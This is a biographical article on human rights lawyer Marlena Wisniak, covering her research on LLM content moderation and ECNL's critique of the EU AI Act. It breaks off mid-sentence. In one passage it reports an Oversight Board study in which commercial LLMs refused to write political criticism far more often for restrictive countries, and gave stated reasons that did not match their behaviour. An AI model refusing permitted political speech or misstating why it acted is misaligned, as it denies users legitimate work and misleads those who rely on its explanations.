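# Marlena Wisniak: career and work on AI and human rights

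## Education and career

Marlena Wisniak is a human rights lawyer who works on artificial intelligence and online platforms. She is Head of Digital at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil liberties organisation in The Hague, according to ECNL's *Team* page. She has also worked on Twitter's legal team and at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, universities and advocacy groups. Her team at ECNL has pressed for changes to the EU's AI law since about 2020. In 2025 she published a long study of how platforms use language models to moderate users' posts.

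### Ideas her work draws on

Content moderation means a platform's decisions to remove, limit, label, rank or leave up what its users post. Software makes a growing share of those decisions, as Wisniak told civil society groups in a webinar for Global Partners Digital's *AI, Human Rights and Engaging in Policymaking* (2022). In ordinary machine learning, people first label example posts, such as by marking which ones count as hate speech. The system then uses patterns in these examples to predict the label of a new post. The prediction will probably be poor if the labels are poor or the new post resembles none of the examples.

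A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to generate and classify language. Only a handful of companies have the data and computing power to build the biggest ones. Wisniak explained to Justin Hendrix in *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation* (2025) that smaller platforms typically license a foundation model (a general model that one developer builds and others adapt) or use an openly available one. They then fine-tune it for their own task by training it further on chosen examples.

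ECNL focuses on civic space, the legal and practical freedom of people and organisations to speak, meet, organise and protest. Laws on registering associations affect civic space, as do facial recognition cameras at demonstrations and filters that delete posts announcing protests.

Human rights treaties bind states, but many of the systems that worry Wisniak belong to companies. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are usually used to address this gap. Under the Principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights in their own operations, and people who suffer harm need a remedy, from a court or a working complaints procedure. For example, if a platform plans an automatic filter for harassment, the state should have laws that prevent abusive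 use of the filter, the company should find out in advance whom it might wrongly silence, and a user whose harmless post disappears should be able to appeal.

The Principles are not binding, which is an obvious weakness. In an essay in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Essays and Scholarship*, Wisniak and her co-author Luca Belli responded that companies across the technology sector have applied them anyway, and that this has led to public reporting on moderation, government requests and appeals. A company's main responsibility under the Principles is human rights due diligence, which means looking for harm its products could do and acting on what it finds. One structured way to look for harm is a human rights impact assessment, in which assessors work out whose rights a product or policy could harm, how badly, and what would prevent or repair the harm.

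### Law school and early work

Wisniak graduated from the University of Geneva and Stanford Law School and was admitted to the Swiss Bar, according to *Marlena Wisniak*, a short biography from the Knight First Amendment Institute. The biography does not date her degrees or her bar admission. It lists her expertise as business and human rights, the field of law that includes the Guiding Principles.

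Wisniak told Hendrix that she started in content moderation around 2011 or 2012, which she called its early days, and "accidentally fell into AI" in 2016. She did not name her employers from that time. Her professional biographies start with the Partnership on AI, so her own recollection is the only evidence for the earlier years, though it fits the "more than ten years" of experience that *Marlena Wisniak*, a Tech Policy Press page, lists. She remembers 2016 to 2018 as a good time to work on AI because hardly anyone else cared about it. Her earlier years in moderation help explain why her later research treats AI as something platforms use on their users' speech.

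### The Partnership on AI

She led the civil society and academic portfolios at the Partnership, a nonprofit that develops shared practices for building and using AI. Its members include technology companies, start-ups, universities and advocacy groups. They guide its research agenda, but the staff reserve the right to reach their own conclusions, according to the Partnership on AI's *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020). Some of its project funding came from the companies whose conduct was under discussion. DeepMind, for example, paid for a fellowship on diversity and inclusion in the AI industry.

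Terah Lyons, the founding executive director of the Partnership on AI, told VentureBeat in *Partnership on AI's Terah Lyons talks ethics washing, moonshots, and power* that she wanted to push companies to behave in ways that did not come naturally to them. She also wanted to help civil society groups and universities deal with those companies in unfamiliar ways. Wisniak seems to have worked mostly on the second task, judging by the names of her portfolios.

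In 2019 the Partnership had more than one hundred members in 13 countries, and over two hundred people came to its annual meeting in London. That year it published a report on the scoring tools that US courts use to estimate the risk a defendant poses. The Partnership called the tools immature and said that courts should stop using them until they met certain minimum requirements. Its ABOUT ML project worked on standard documentation to explain how people should use a machine learning system. The Partnership also set up a committee of researchers, advocates and media experts to deal with manipulated video, and planned to host a fellow in 2020 to bring underrepresented groups into all of its work.

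None of Wisniak's biographies connects her with a particular project or gives the date she joined, so these examples only show the kind of place it was. Still, she has since repeatedly asked companies to consult the people a system will affect while they are still designing it, a practice usually called stakeholder engagement, and the plan for the fellow is close to this.

### ECNL, Twitter and ECNL again

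She had left the Partnership by March 2021. Mozilla Festival's *Marlena Wisniak* (2021) described her that month as ECNL's Senior Advisor on AI and Human Rights, who had been at the Partnership "until recently". It did not mention Twitter. She was still at ECNL, as Senior Advisor for Digital Rights, when she gave her introductory webinar for Global Partners Digital. The organisation published the transcripts in *AI, Human Rights and Engaging in Policymaking (webinar series)* (2021), a page dated 3 December, though the session may have taken place earlier.

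Her job at Twitter is harder to date. An undated biography from the Knight First Amendment Institute lists her at ECNL, with Twitter as the job she held "until recently" and the Partnership before that. Her essay with Belli for the institute refers to the situation in November 2022, so the biography may well come from about that time or a little later. By October 2023 she was speaking for ECNL at an international conference.

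Wisniak has most likely worked at ECNL twice, first joining from the Partnership by early 2021, later moving to Twitter, and returning to ECNL by the autumn of 2023. This is an inference, as her biographies do not mention two periods, and she could have kept an advisory role at ECNL while working at Twitter.

She "oversaw content governance" on Twitter's legal team, according to several of her biographies. Content governance generally means the rules on what users may post and the procedures for applying them. It is unclear how much of this work she was responsible for or how many people she managed. When talking to Hendrix, she began to say that she had overseen the legal department, then corrected herself to content governance, which matches the biographies. None of the biographies places her on Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, which Rumman Chowdhury led.

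ECNL has existed for more than twenty years and works on laws that affect civil society organisations, in more than 28 countries according to Just Peace The Hague's *European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL)*. It aims to enable people, movements and organisations to use their freedoms of association, assembly and participation, and their right to privacy. It has public benefit status in the Netherlands, according to Devex's *European Center for Not-for-Profit Law Stichting (ECNL)*. Wisniak told Hendrix that most of the staff are lawyers, but that they also do research and advocacy.

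Wisniak said she believed the digital team started in 2020. If she is right, she was there within about a year of its start. The team has focused on AI from the beginning, especially surveillance, including biometric surveillance (which identifies people by their faces or bodies), and social media platforms. It assesses these technologies against the rights to privacy, expression, assembly, association and non-discrimination. The team appears to be small. Of the fifteen staff ECNL lists, only Wisniak and Karolina Iwanska, a senior legal advisor, have "digital" in their titles, though colleagues with other titles may well contribute.

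Wisniak was previously Senior Legal Manager, the title given in her profile at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, and on her guest author page at Just Security, an online journal of law and security. Hendrix still used that title in July 2025. ECNL and Tech Policy Press now list her as Head of Digital, and Tech Policy Press describes her as leading global research, policy and advocacy on AI and emerging technologies. Her title therefore probably changed after mid-2025.

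### Talks and publications

The webinar for Global Partners Digital, the first in a series of four, is a good example of how Wisniak explains AI to people without technical training. She told the audience that they did not need to understand machine learning in detail. She thinks people pay too much attention to the algorithm and too little to the results of using it.

Her main example was software that screens job applications. She used McKane Andrus's description of machine learning as a search through historical data for patterns that lead to success, given some definition of success. In hiring, it is hard to define success, or the "best" candidate, without relying on somebody's biases. Amazon built a hiring tool that marked applicants down for being women. Wisniak pointed out that the harm can compound, since one system's decisions may become training data for the next.

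She then discussed who holds power over AI. Private companies lead its development, mostly in the Global North and for customers there, and confidentiality agreements keep outsiders from seeing how the systems work. Communities that ask for a say often hear that they lack the technical skills. Wisniak called this a way of excluding them and urged her listeners to bring their concerns and expertise to policymakers regardless. Her argument is strongest on questions of harm, where the people affected may know things that an engineer does not. It is weaker on how a group without technical help could check a company's claims about its own system.

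In October 2023 she spoke for ECNL at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy. In one session, *Marginalized Voices in AI Human Rights Impact Assessments*, she joined speakers from the Canadian government, the chat platform Discord, the business consultancy BSR and EngageMedia, a civil society group from the Asia-Pacific region. The plan was to work through a case study with the audience, assessing how an AI system might affect freedom of expression, assembly and association. In its proposal ECNL argued that AI systems disproportionately harm women, especially those in the Global South, who generally have no part in designing them. An assessment that left these women out would be likely to miss those harms.

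On 10 October 2023, she also gave a twenty-minute talk at the Internet Governance Forum, *Framework for Meaningful Engagement in AI*, on how to carry out that kind of consultation. She later spent a year on a consultation project with Discord.

She and Belli have written about recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute proposes "nutrition labels" for these systems, so that people outside a company can measure and compare what the software does. They link the proposal to the Guiding Principles, which call on companies to report on their products internally and publicly. Labels would be one way for a social media company to do that.

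Wisniak and Belli returned to the subject on 19 August 2024 in *Measuring and Understanding Amplification on Social Media Platforms*. They argued that the fascination with generative AI was drawing attention away from less glamorous systems that people use every day and that already cause significant harm. Wisniak was by then working on generative AI herself, which resulted in ECNL's report *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*. Discussing the report with Hendrix in summer 2025, she said that she was "not a hype person" and had wanted to find out what language models could do for content moderation.

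## Her research on language models in content moderation

In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, Wisniak examined how platforms' use of LLMs to moderate users' posts affects people's rights. Most of the researchers and advocates she knew were asking how to moderate chatbots' output instead. She told Hendrix that the two questions are hard to separate, because how developers restrict a model's own answers also affects how it judges other people's posts.

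### How she did the research

The work took about a year. In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, Wisniak (2025) thanks the Omidyar Network, a US philanthropic organisation, for its support. She and her colleagues reviewed more than 200 papers, mostly in computer science, and assessed what they found under international human rights law, one right at a time. ECNL's announcement of the report, also titled *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (14 April 2025), lists the people she consulted, including Meta's human rights team, machine learning staff at Discord and researchers at Jigsaw, a unit of Google.

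She did not test any models herself, and platforms told her little about theirs. Several spoke to her off the record but were still vague, so she could not learn how accurate their systems were or how they used them in appeals. She therefore worked out some of the harms in the report by reasoning about what might go wrong, then asked engineers and others whether they could happen. This is a sensible method when companies disclose so little, but it does not show how often the harms occur.

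Wisniak told Hendrix that the report gave platforms a human rights impact assessment "handed to them on a silver platter". In the report itself, however, she writes that it does not follow the method of a formal assessment and covers the sector as a whole, so companies would still have to assess their own products.

In February 2024, Meta announced that it had started testing LLMs trained on its Community Standards and that they seemed to do better than its existing systems. Wisniak notes that Meta also used LLMs to remove posts from the human review queue when it was highly confident that the posts broke no rules.

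### One model behind many platforms

Her most prominent argument is about concentration of power. Since most platforms build on a few foundation models, a judgment built into one will spread to every platform that uses it and does not change that judgment. In her hypothetical example, if Meta's Llama model treated pro-Palestinian posts as terrorist content, a smaller platform using Llama would do the same unless it had fine-tuned the model on that point. The sources she cites for this example concern Meta's moderation of its own platforms, not Llama's behaviour on other companies' platforms.

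To avoid this, platforms can either fine-tune the model on their own decisions or put their written policy into the prompt and ask whether a post violates it. OpenAI says GPT-4 can follow a long policy document and adapt at once when the policy changes. If so, the outcome should depend on the platform's rules, not the developer's.

Wisniak replies that platforms are unlikely to find and correct every bias. This is convincing for biases that nobody at the platform has noticed. A platform can forbid praise of terrorist groups, but the result still depends on whether the model classifies a particular Arabic phrase as praise. She also concedes that platforms are unlikely to use a single provider's model for all their moderation soon, and advises them to use several.

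*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) provides some newer evidence on whether restrictions can spread through models. For this study, the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked ten commercial LLMs to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% about permissive ones. The Board sent its requests from Australia, mostly to servers in the United States, so no local law explains the difference. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing Thai law on insulting the monarchy.

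This supports the idea that one country's restrictions can reach users elsewhere through a model. It is weaker evidence about moderation, because a model that refuses to write a flyer might still leave up someone else's. The Board used a small number of prompts and could not determine what caused the refusals.

### Protests and crises

Wisniak likes to call machine learning "steroids on stats", and it works poorly on posts unlike its training examples. Protesters usually oppose a majority or a powerful institution, and wars and uprisings are rare, so the training data contains relatively few posts from those situations. The press skews the data further by covering violent protests more than peaceful ones. Wisniak gives the example of people mobilising against an oppressive government who write "annihilate the enemy" without planning any violence. A moderation system may delete the post as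 a threat. It may also miss a new slur that spreads during a conflict.

A model won't necessarily misjudge everything rare. LLMs can often handle a new task from instructions or a few examples, which is one of their main advantages over older classifiers. In one test that Wisniak cites, an LLM given context decoded up to 98.5% of the altered words that users write to get past filters, such as "le$bean". She also accepts that a platform could reduce the problem by fine-tuning on protest posts from its own users. That should help with familiar kinds of protest, but it will help less in the first days of a crisis, before anyone has collected examples.

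She discussed this with other specialists on a panel she moderated at the Internet Governance Forum on 24 June 2025. Digital Watch's *Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025), which gives the date, misspells her name as "Marlene Owizniak". The forum's own captions, IGF's *Generative AI and LLMs in Content Moderation Rights and Risks* (2025), spell it correctly. David Sullivan, who leads the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an industry group that includes Google and Meta, agreed with her on this point, saying that models do badly with new problems that their training data does not adequately represent.

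Marwa Fatafta of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, gave examples of such errors. In 2021 Instagram wrongly labelled Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem a terrorist organisation and removed posts with its hashtag while people were using it to report that Israeli forces had stormed the mosque. She also said that Meta's automated systems had been wrong about terrorist content in Arabic 70% of the time, according to the forum's captions, or 77%, according to Digital Watch. Her examples show that automated moderation can fail badly in a crisis, but they mostly involve older systems, so they don't show how much better or worse an LLM would do.

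### Languages with little data

LLMs have far more text to learn from in English than in any other language. For many languages, developers rely on machine translations, or on narrow sources such as Wikipedia and religious texts, which do not reflect how people talk. Developers also have to trade performance in one language against another, a problem that researchers call the "curse of multilinguality". Wisniak warns that companies may favour the languages of wealthy regions.

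A language can have many millions of speakers and still lack data. Dhanaraj Thakur, research director at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US policy group, gave Swahili and Tamil as examples on the panel. He also said that general text is not enough, because a developer who wants to detect hate speech in Quechua needs examples of hate speech in that language. Many users also mix two languages in the same conversation.

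Testing often has the same gap, since many safety tests are direct translations of English ones. Before the 2024 European Parliament elections, developers fine-tuned some chatbots not to answer English questions about the vote, but the chatbots kept giving wrong answers in other languages.

However, moderation served speakers of these languages poorly before LLMs. Fatafta said that in 2021 Meta had no classifier for hate speech in Hebrew, though it had one for Arabic. According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, Facebook's decisions outside the United States used to ignore local languages and politics. A mediocre LLM could improve on that, and Wisniak accepts that LLMs might help in under-resourced languages. Uneven quality is a good reason to measure errors separately in each language, but not in itself a reason to keep the older systems.

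It is also unclear how large the gap still is. The Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* (2025), which summarises an October 2025 discussion among the Initiative's members, repeats the finding that LLMs moderate unevenly across languages. It relies on a CDT paper from 2023. According to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, Dave Willner, a Stanford researcher whom Wisniak consulted, has listed performance across languages and cultures among the field's unanswered questions.

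Wisniak sees promise in small models that communities build for themselves. InkubaLM, from the African company Lelapa AI, covers five African languages, and native speakers helped write its training data. It performs about as well as larger models on translation and detecting the emotional tone of text. Neither task is moderation, so it is not yet clear whether such models would moderate content well.

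### Who corrects the models

After the first stage of training, developers have people rate a model's answers, then train it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Other people look for prompts that make the model behave badly, which is known as red-teaming. Wisniak argues that the people who do this work are too alike. She told Hendrix that they are usually "Stanford graduates" or come from other elite institutions, and that she had never heard of anyone from a marginalised group being invited.

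Wisniak cites Billy Perrigo's 2023 report in TIME that OpenAI used Kenyan workers, paid less than $2 an hour, to make ChatGPT less toxic. In her chapter on discrimination, she writes that companies outsource the labelling to underpaid workers in poorer countries, while a culturally uniform group, often in Silicon Valley, writes the guidelines. Workers in Nairobi who have to apply a definition of hate speech written in California add little of their own judgment.

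The argument is therefore stronger about who writes the rules than about who does the rating. Her evidence for it is mostly her own experience and that of specialists she spoke to. One exception, which she mentions herself, is PRISM, a dataset that researchers built from the feedback of a more representative group of people.

### Where to appeal

A platform could correct a classifier it had built itself after a mistake, but if it licenses an LLM, it may not know why the model flagged a post, and the developer may not know either. Wisniak argues that this blurs responsibility and leaves users unsure where to complain.

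In most cases, though, the obvious place for users to appeal is the platform that removed the post. In the EU, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires the platform to give its reasons, whoever built the software. The confusion is also older than LLMs. Before Facebook announced the Oversight Board in 2018, its users often did not know how to appeal or which rule they had supposedly broken.

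Her concern makes more sense when applied to successful appeals. The platform can restore the post but may not be able to fix the model, so the same mistake could happen again on that platform and elsewhere. She advises platforms to negotiate contracts that set performance standards, allow audits and specify who is liable for harm.

### Why she opposes automated removal

Wisniak concludes that it is too risky, "at least today", to let LLMs remove posts automatically. She expects too many false positives (permitted posts that the system removes) and false negatives (violations that it misses), with both harming marginalised groups most. On the panel, however, she said that LLMs are typically more accurate than older systems and better at judging context.

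The accuracy figures in her report vary widely. In a 2024 paper, one LLM moderator was right about 92.3% of permitted posts but caught only 43.1% of violations. Researchers at Google reported that LLMs could agree with human verdicts 90% of the time on a set of 50,000 comments. Wisniak knew of no independent research that confirmed the companies' claims.

Most of a moderation system's removals can be wrong even if its accuracy is high, because most posts break no rule. Suppose that users write 1,000,000 posts, that 1% of them break the rules, and that the system is right 95% of the time on both kinds of post. It removes 9,500 of the 10,000 violations. It also removes 49,500 of the 990,000 permitted posts, or 5%, so about 16% of its removals are correct. The table below also shows the result with 99% accuracy on permitted posts, and with the rates from the 2024 paper.

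| Accuracy on violations | Accuracy on permitted posts | Violations removed | Permitted posts removed | Correct removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 95% | 99% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 43.1% | 92.3% | 4,310 | 76,230 | 5% |

If the system still caught 95% of violations, it would have to leave up roughly 99.9% of permitted posts for nine in ten removals to be correct. A system that removed nothing would classify 99% of all posts correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor measure here.

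The example assumes that the system checks every post. If it instead checked only posts that users had reported, and 30% of those broke the rules, the system with 95% accuracy would be correct in about 89% of its removals. The way a platform uses a model can therefore matter as much as the model's quality.

Platforms also choose how certain a system must be before it acts. If they demand less certainty, they catch more violations but remove more permitted posts. Fatafta said that after the attack of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the certainty required to hide Arabic comments, especially those from Palestine, from about 85% to 25%.

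Wisniak's judgment probably holds less well for newer models on some kinds of content. The tests she cites are old by the standards of the field. Participants in the Global Network Initiative's discussion thought that moderation tools had improved significantly in a few years, though they still missed nuance and intent. The tools did fairly well when the post alone was enough to decide, as with nudity, and much worse when the decision depended on outside facts, as with misinformation. Automated removal may now be defensible in some clear-cut categories. For protest, satire and reclaimed slurs, whether it is defensible depends on how often current models misjudge permitted posts in each language. Wisniak could not get those figures from platforms in 2025, so her caution is reasonable, though it applies to the models of that time.

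### The uses she supports

Wisniak is more hopeful about using LLMs to help users and moderators. Before someone posts, a model could suggest less abusive wording or link to official information about an election. She worries about this going too far and creating a "Big Brother-type experience" in which software monitors people as they type. After a removal, a model could show the user which rule the post broke and how to appeal. For an hour-long video, the model could also identify the exact passage that broke the rule.

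She would also let LLMs sort appeals but not decide them, because deciding them would mean one automated system checking another. Moderators could use LLMs to handle simple cases first, spot trends or get a second opinion. These uses are safer mainly because a person can ignore a bad suggestion, whereas a wrongful automated removal takes effect at once.

Explanations are the weakest part of her proposal. She acknowledges that an LLM may misstate the reason for a decision, and the Oversight Board found a similar problem in 2026. Some models refused to write flyers criticising leaders such as Xi Jinping, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump. The Board warned that the reasons a model gives do not reliably explain its behaviour. A user who receives a false reason may appeal on the wrong grounds. A notice that quotes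 the rule and the offending passage would probably be safer than the model's own explanation.

At the end of the panel, she wondered whether platforms would deploy LLMs at all, given how expensive they are to run. By that October, according to the Global Network Initiative, moderation teams were expanding their use of LLMs to help manage appeals, draft notices and shape policy, which are close to the uses she recommends.

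She does not accept that LLMs will make life better for human moderators. In her view, the companies' real aim is to replace moderators and save money, and a company that cared about them would hire more of them and pay them better. Sullivan was more optimistic, saying that LLMs could spare people from viewing the worst material. A drawback of her own approach is that the people who make the final decisions have to keep looking at some of that material.

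### Her advice to lawmakers

Wisniak would rather build on general duties, like those in the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act, than have a special law on LLM moderation. Her first recommendation is that lawmakers should not require or encourage automated moderation without human oversight. A legal deadline can have that effect without mentioning AI. She told Hendrix that if platforms have to remove a post within an hour, they will have to automate, and they will remove many permitted posts. Wisniak also opposes mandates like one Hendrix suggested a government might impose, which would require platforms to use AI to explain every decision.

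She also wants the law to require human review of LLM decisions, especially removals. This would be expensive. In the first example above, the system flags 59,000 posts out of a million, and reviewing them at one minute each would take nearly 1,000 hours. The rule would be much easier to follow if platforms used LLMs on a narrower set of posts.

Her third main request is that platforms be required to disclose how they use LLMs, how accurate the systems are and what happens in appeals. She also says they should tell users when an LLM has acted on their posts. This is probably her strongest recommendation, since outsiders cannot test most of her other claims without such data. She would also make human rights impact assessments mandatory. She told Hendrix that the recommendations came last and that her team lacked the capacity to go into depth, so she hoped to develop them in a second version.

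### Influence

ECNL's *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, a later page about the project, credits the research with shifting the debate on AI moderation from efficiency towards rights. It also says that "industry leaders and civil society" have used the report and that it has informed policy discussions at the EU, the Council of Europe, the UN and the OECD. These are ECNL's own claims, and the page does not name any company, organisation or official who has used the work. On the panel, Fatafta praised the report for drawing attention to the lack of proper impact assessments. Her praise is not fully independent, because the people Wisniak consulted included two of Fatafta's colleagues at Access Now.

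## The EU AI Act, state surveillance and impact assessments

Wisniak told Hendrix in mid-2025 that ECNL had been working "behind the scenes" on the EU AI Act for five years. That would mean ECNL started before the European Commission proposed the law in 2021. The Act sets duties according to risk. It bans a few uses of AI, imposes strict requirements on "high-risk" ones, such as software that assesses asylum seekers, and regulates the rest much more lightly.

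ECNL wanted wider bans, no blanket exemption for national security, and a duty on public authorities and companies to check, before using a high-risk system, how it would affect people's rights. It got the duty, but in a weaker form than it asked for. ECNL's *Packed with loopholes* (2024) credits the organisation with convincing the EU institutions that such checks were necessary. Other groups also campaigned on the Act, so it is hard to say how much ECNL achieved on its own.

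Wisniak's own part is even harder to isolate. She told Hendrix what "we" had done, and no public source credits her with a particular amendment. ECNL wrote *Packed with loopholes* with two other groups, Liberties and the European Civic Forum, and the paper names no individual author. She may have been at Twitter for some of the negotiations, but she was writing as a member of ECNL by October 2022, and the European Parliament did not approve the Act until 13 March 2024.

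### Five flaws

ECNL concluded that the Act put industry, security services and the police ahead of civic space and the rule of law, and listed five flaws.

| Flaw | Main provision | ECNL's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Loopholes in the bans | Article 5 | Police may still use live facial recognition to find missing people, prevent terrorist attacks or identify suspects in serious crimes. |
| Companies judge their own risk | Article 6(3) | A provider can decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, and so avoid most duties. |
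| Weak impact assessments | Article 27 | Organisations must list possible harms but need not prevent them or consult anyone. |
| National security | Article 2(3) | Governments can escape the whole Act, including its bans. |
| Little role for civil society | Articles 67 and 85 | Groups get seats on an advisory forum but cannot represent protesters in complaints. |

The Act's bans are limited. For example, it forbids emotion recognition at work and in schools, but not at borders or in police interviews. It also forbids using a profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, but police may use such a prediction to support an officer's own assessment.

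The AI Act lets providers exempt their own systems from the high-risk rules, but ECNL makes this loophole sound wider than it is. The exemption, in Article 6(3), is meant for systems that do minor or preparatory tasks, such as sorting benefit applications by date. It does not cover systems that profile people, so a program that scores each applicant's risk of fraud would still count as high-risk. ECNL is more persuasive on enforcement, because regulators with small budgets have to find the providers who wrongly exempt themselves.

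Article 85 lets any person or organisation report a breach, so a civil liberties group could probably complain in its own name about cameras at a march. It could not complain on behalf of the marchers, although it could act for consumers harmed by a credit score. The authority would have to take the group's complaint into account but would not have to answer it.

### The national security exemption

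Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from the Act when they are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an intelligence agency or a private contractor.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids police from using live facial recognition cameras to identify people at a demonstration unless they have a permitted reason, such as searching for an abducted child. If the government uses the same cameras exclusively for national security, the ban does not apply, and the Act does not require anyone to consider the demonstrators' rights.

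Hungary criminalised taking part in Pride events and used facial recognition against protesters, according to *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (2026), by Ashwin Prabu, who was a fellow at ECNL, and Wisniak. They think Hungary may have breached Article 5 of the AI Act, and ECNL has urged the Commission to start legal proceedings. Hungary had not invoked national security when they wrote, but they worry that it easily could.

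Using the national security exemption might be harder than they suggest, because it covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Police who identify people to fine them for joining a banned march are doing ordinary law enforcement. Under the Act's preamble, an exempt system falls under the Act if someone uses it for law enforcement. But governments often classify these systems, so the people who could challenge a false national security claim may never hear of it.

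ECNL accepts that national security can justify exceptions, but it objects to the Act granting one automatically. It argues that a court or regulator should have to decide case by case whether an exception is justified.

The usual reply is that the EU had no choice, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. Article 2(3) of the AI Act arguably just repeats that limit on the EU's powers. This is a good argument about what an intelligence agency does itself, but it is weaker for the companies that supply the agency, because the Act largely regulates products on the EU market, which is within the EU's powers.

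The EU's Court of Justice also held in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about French rules on keeping telecoms data, that a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. It linked national security to threats that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. In *SpaceNet* (2022), it held that a state can order companies to keep everyone's data only when it faces a national security threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable", and only for a limited period.

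Prabu and Wisniak want courts to apply these conditions to the AI Act, but they acknowledge that whether rulings on electronic communications extend to AI is unsettled. One obstacle is that those rulings depended on duties that states had placed on private companies, whereas Article 2(3) exempts private companies along with the state.

Even if the exemption holds, other law may still apply. ECNL (2022) published a legal opinion while the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was drafting an AI convention. ECNL pointed out that the Council's human rights treaties do not exclude defence and military matters. The European Convention on Human Rights allows states to restrict privacy for national security, but only by law and only as far as necessary. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Moscow police had violated a peaceful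 protester's rights by using facial recognition to identify and find him.

A Hungarian marcher could rely on the same Convention, but would usually have to go through the national courts first, after the harm was done. The AI Act is supposed to make authorities check before they switch the cameras on.

### How far governments stretch the term

Prabu and Wisniak's article gives examples of governments citing national security to refuse access to systems that have little to do with it. In 2017 Spain introduced BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. When Civio, a Spanish civil society group, asked for the source code in 2018, the government refused on national security grounds. In 2025 the Supreme Court ordered it to hand over the code. Serbia, which is not an EU member, gave the same reason for refusing its equality commissioner access to an algorithm used in social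 services.

Both disputes concerned access to information, and neither government relied on the AI Act. A program for electricity vouchers would not qualify under Article 2(3) anyway. But the disputes show that officials will invoke national security even where it seems unlikely to apply, and that disproving such a claim can take seven years.

The French examples are closer to real security work. Since 2015, French law has let the intelligence services run algorithms on large sets of communications metadata to look for possible terrorists, and a 2024 law extended this to foreign interference. Prabu and Wisniak also discuss the cameras used to detect "abnormal behavior" in crowds at the 2024 Paris Olympics. They write that ECNL and other groups had warned that the AI Act prohibits such a system. In 2024, however, ECNL cited the French system as one the Act would fail to prohibit. ECNL's 2024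 reading seems more likely to be right, since the ban on biometric categorisation covers attempts to infer traits such as race or sexuality, not unusual movement in a crowd.

ECNL believes that the AI Act was decisive in getting a similar exemption into the Council of Europe's convention. ECNL later helped with the Council's handbook on AI and human rights, which explains how existing rights apply to policing and public security. ECNL's *Closing the national security gap in AI policy and regulation* reports that the handbook includes its recommendations. The handbook can guide officials who want to comply, but it does not close the gap in the law.

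### Her writing on counterterrorism

Wisniak argued against blanket exemptions before the AI Act was finished. On 28 October 2022 she published an article in Just Security, *Emerging Tech Has a Front-Row Seat at India-Hosted UN Counterterrorism Meeting*, about a meeting of the UN Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee in Mumbai and New Delhi. The Security Council had told states in 2017 to collect biometric data, and she thought it was now pushing them further without showing that the technology worked.

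She wrote that there was "little to no evidence" that emerging technologies prevent terrorism, but that there was evidence of harm. Privacy International, a campaign group, had looked at biometric systems in Iraq, Afghanistan and Israel/Palestine and found many of the claims made for them unsubstantiated. ECNL's research with seven groups from the Global South had found governments using biometrics on protesters and dissidents in countries including India, Mexico, Turkey, Uganda and Thailand. She was probably referring to ECNL's *CT and Tech* (2023).

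Ruchira Kamboj, who chaired the committee, was more positive. In UN News' *UN counter-terrorism body backs innovations to fight digital terror* (2022), she said the technology could be "a very effective and powerful tool" if states fully respected human rights. Wisniak wouldn't dispute that condition, but she wants states to show that a system works, and to assess its effects on rights, before they deploy it. Security services could fairly answer that they can't publish their successes, but they should still let an independent body see the evidence in confidence before a system is deployed.

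A year later, she set out her alternative to blanket exemptions in a letter that followed a White House meeting on 14 November 2023. *White House National Security Council Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence* (Wisniak, 2023) gave the US government two options for international agreements on AI. The agreements could omit any mention of national security and let courts weigh it under existing human rights treaties, or they could name it as a legitimate reason to restrict rights, provided that the restriction has a clear basis in law and is proportionate. Under either option, a government could use AI against a real threat but would have to justify doing so.

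She thought the use of some technologies could never be justified. The letter called for bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing and facial recognition that enables mass surveillance in public places, with no exceptions for counterterrorism or criminal investigations. This is somewhat at odds with her case-by-case approach elsewhere. A ban without exceptions would also stop police from using facial recognition to search a railway station for a kidnapped child, which the AI Act permits. The best argument for such a ban is that cameras and databases set up for rare cases can easily be used at protests.

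In the same letter, she criticised the US for opposing the immediate application of the Council of Europe's convention to private companies. She also warned policymakers not to let "existential risks" distract them from harm AI was already causing.

Others have since made a similar case about the AI Act. In Just Security's *Will the Next U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Hold States Accountable* (2026), Tomaso Falchetta of Privacy International and Romain Lanneau of Statewatch argued that governments are especially likely to invoke the Act's security exemptions in the name of counterterrorism. They added that data protection law is not a reliable substitute because it also exempts many intelligence agencies.

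### What Article 27 requires

Where the Act does apply, its main tool for checking a system's effect on people is the fundamental rights impact assessment. Under Article 27, the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must carry out the assessment, not the developer. The requirement applies only to high-risk systems, except those used in critical infrastructure such as power grids. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers therefore don't have to assess their recruitment software, even though it is on the high-risk list.

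Before first using the system, the deployer has to describe:
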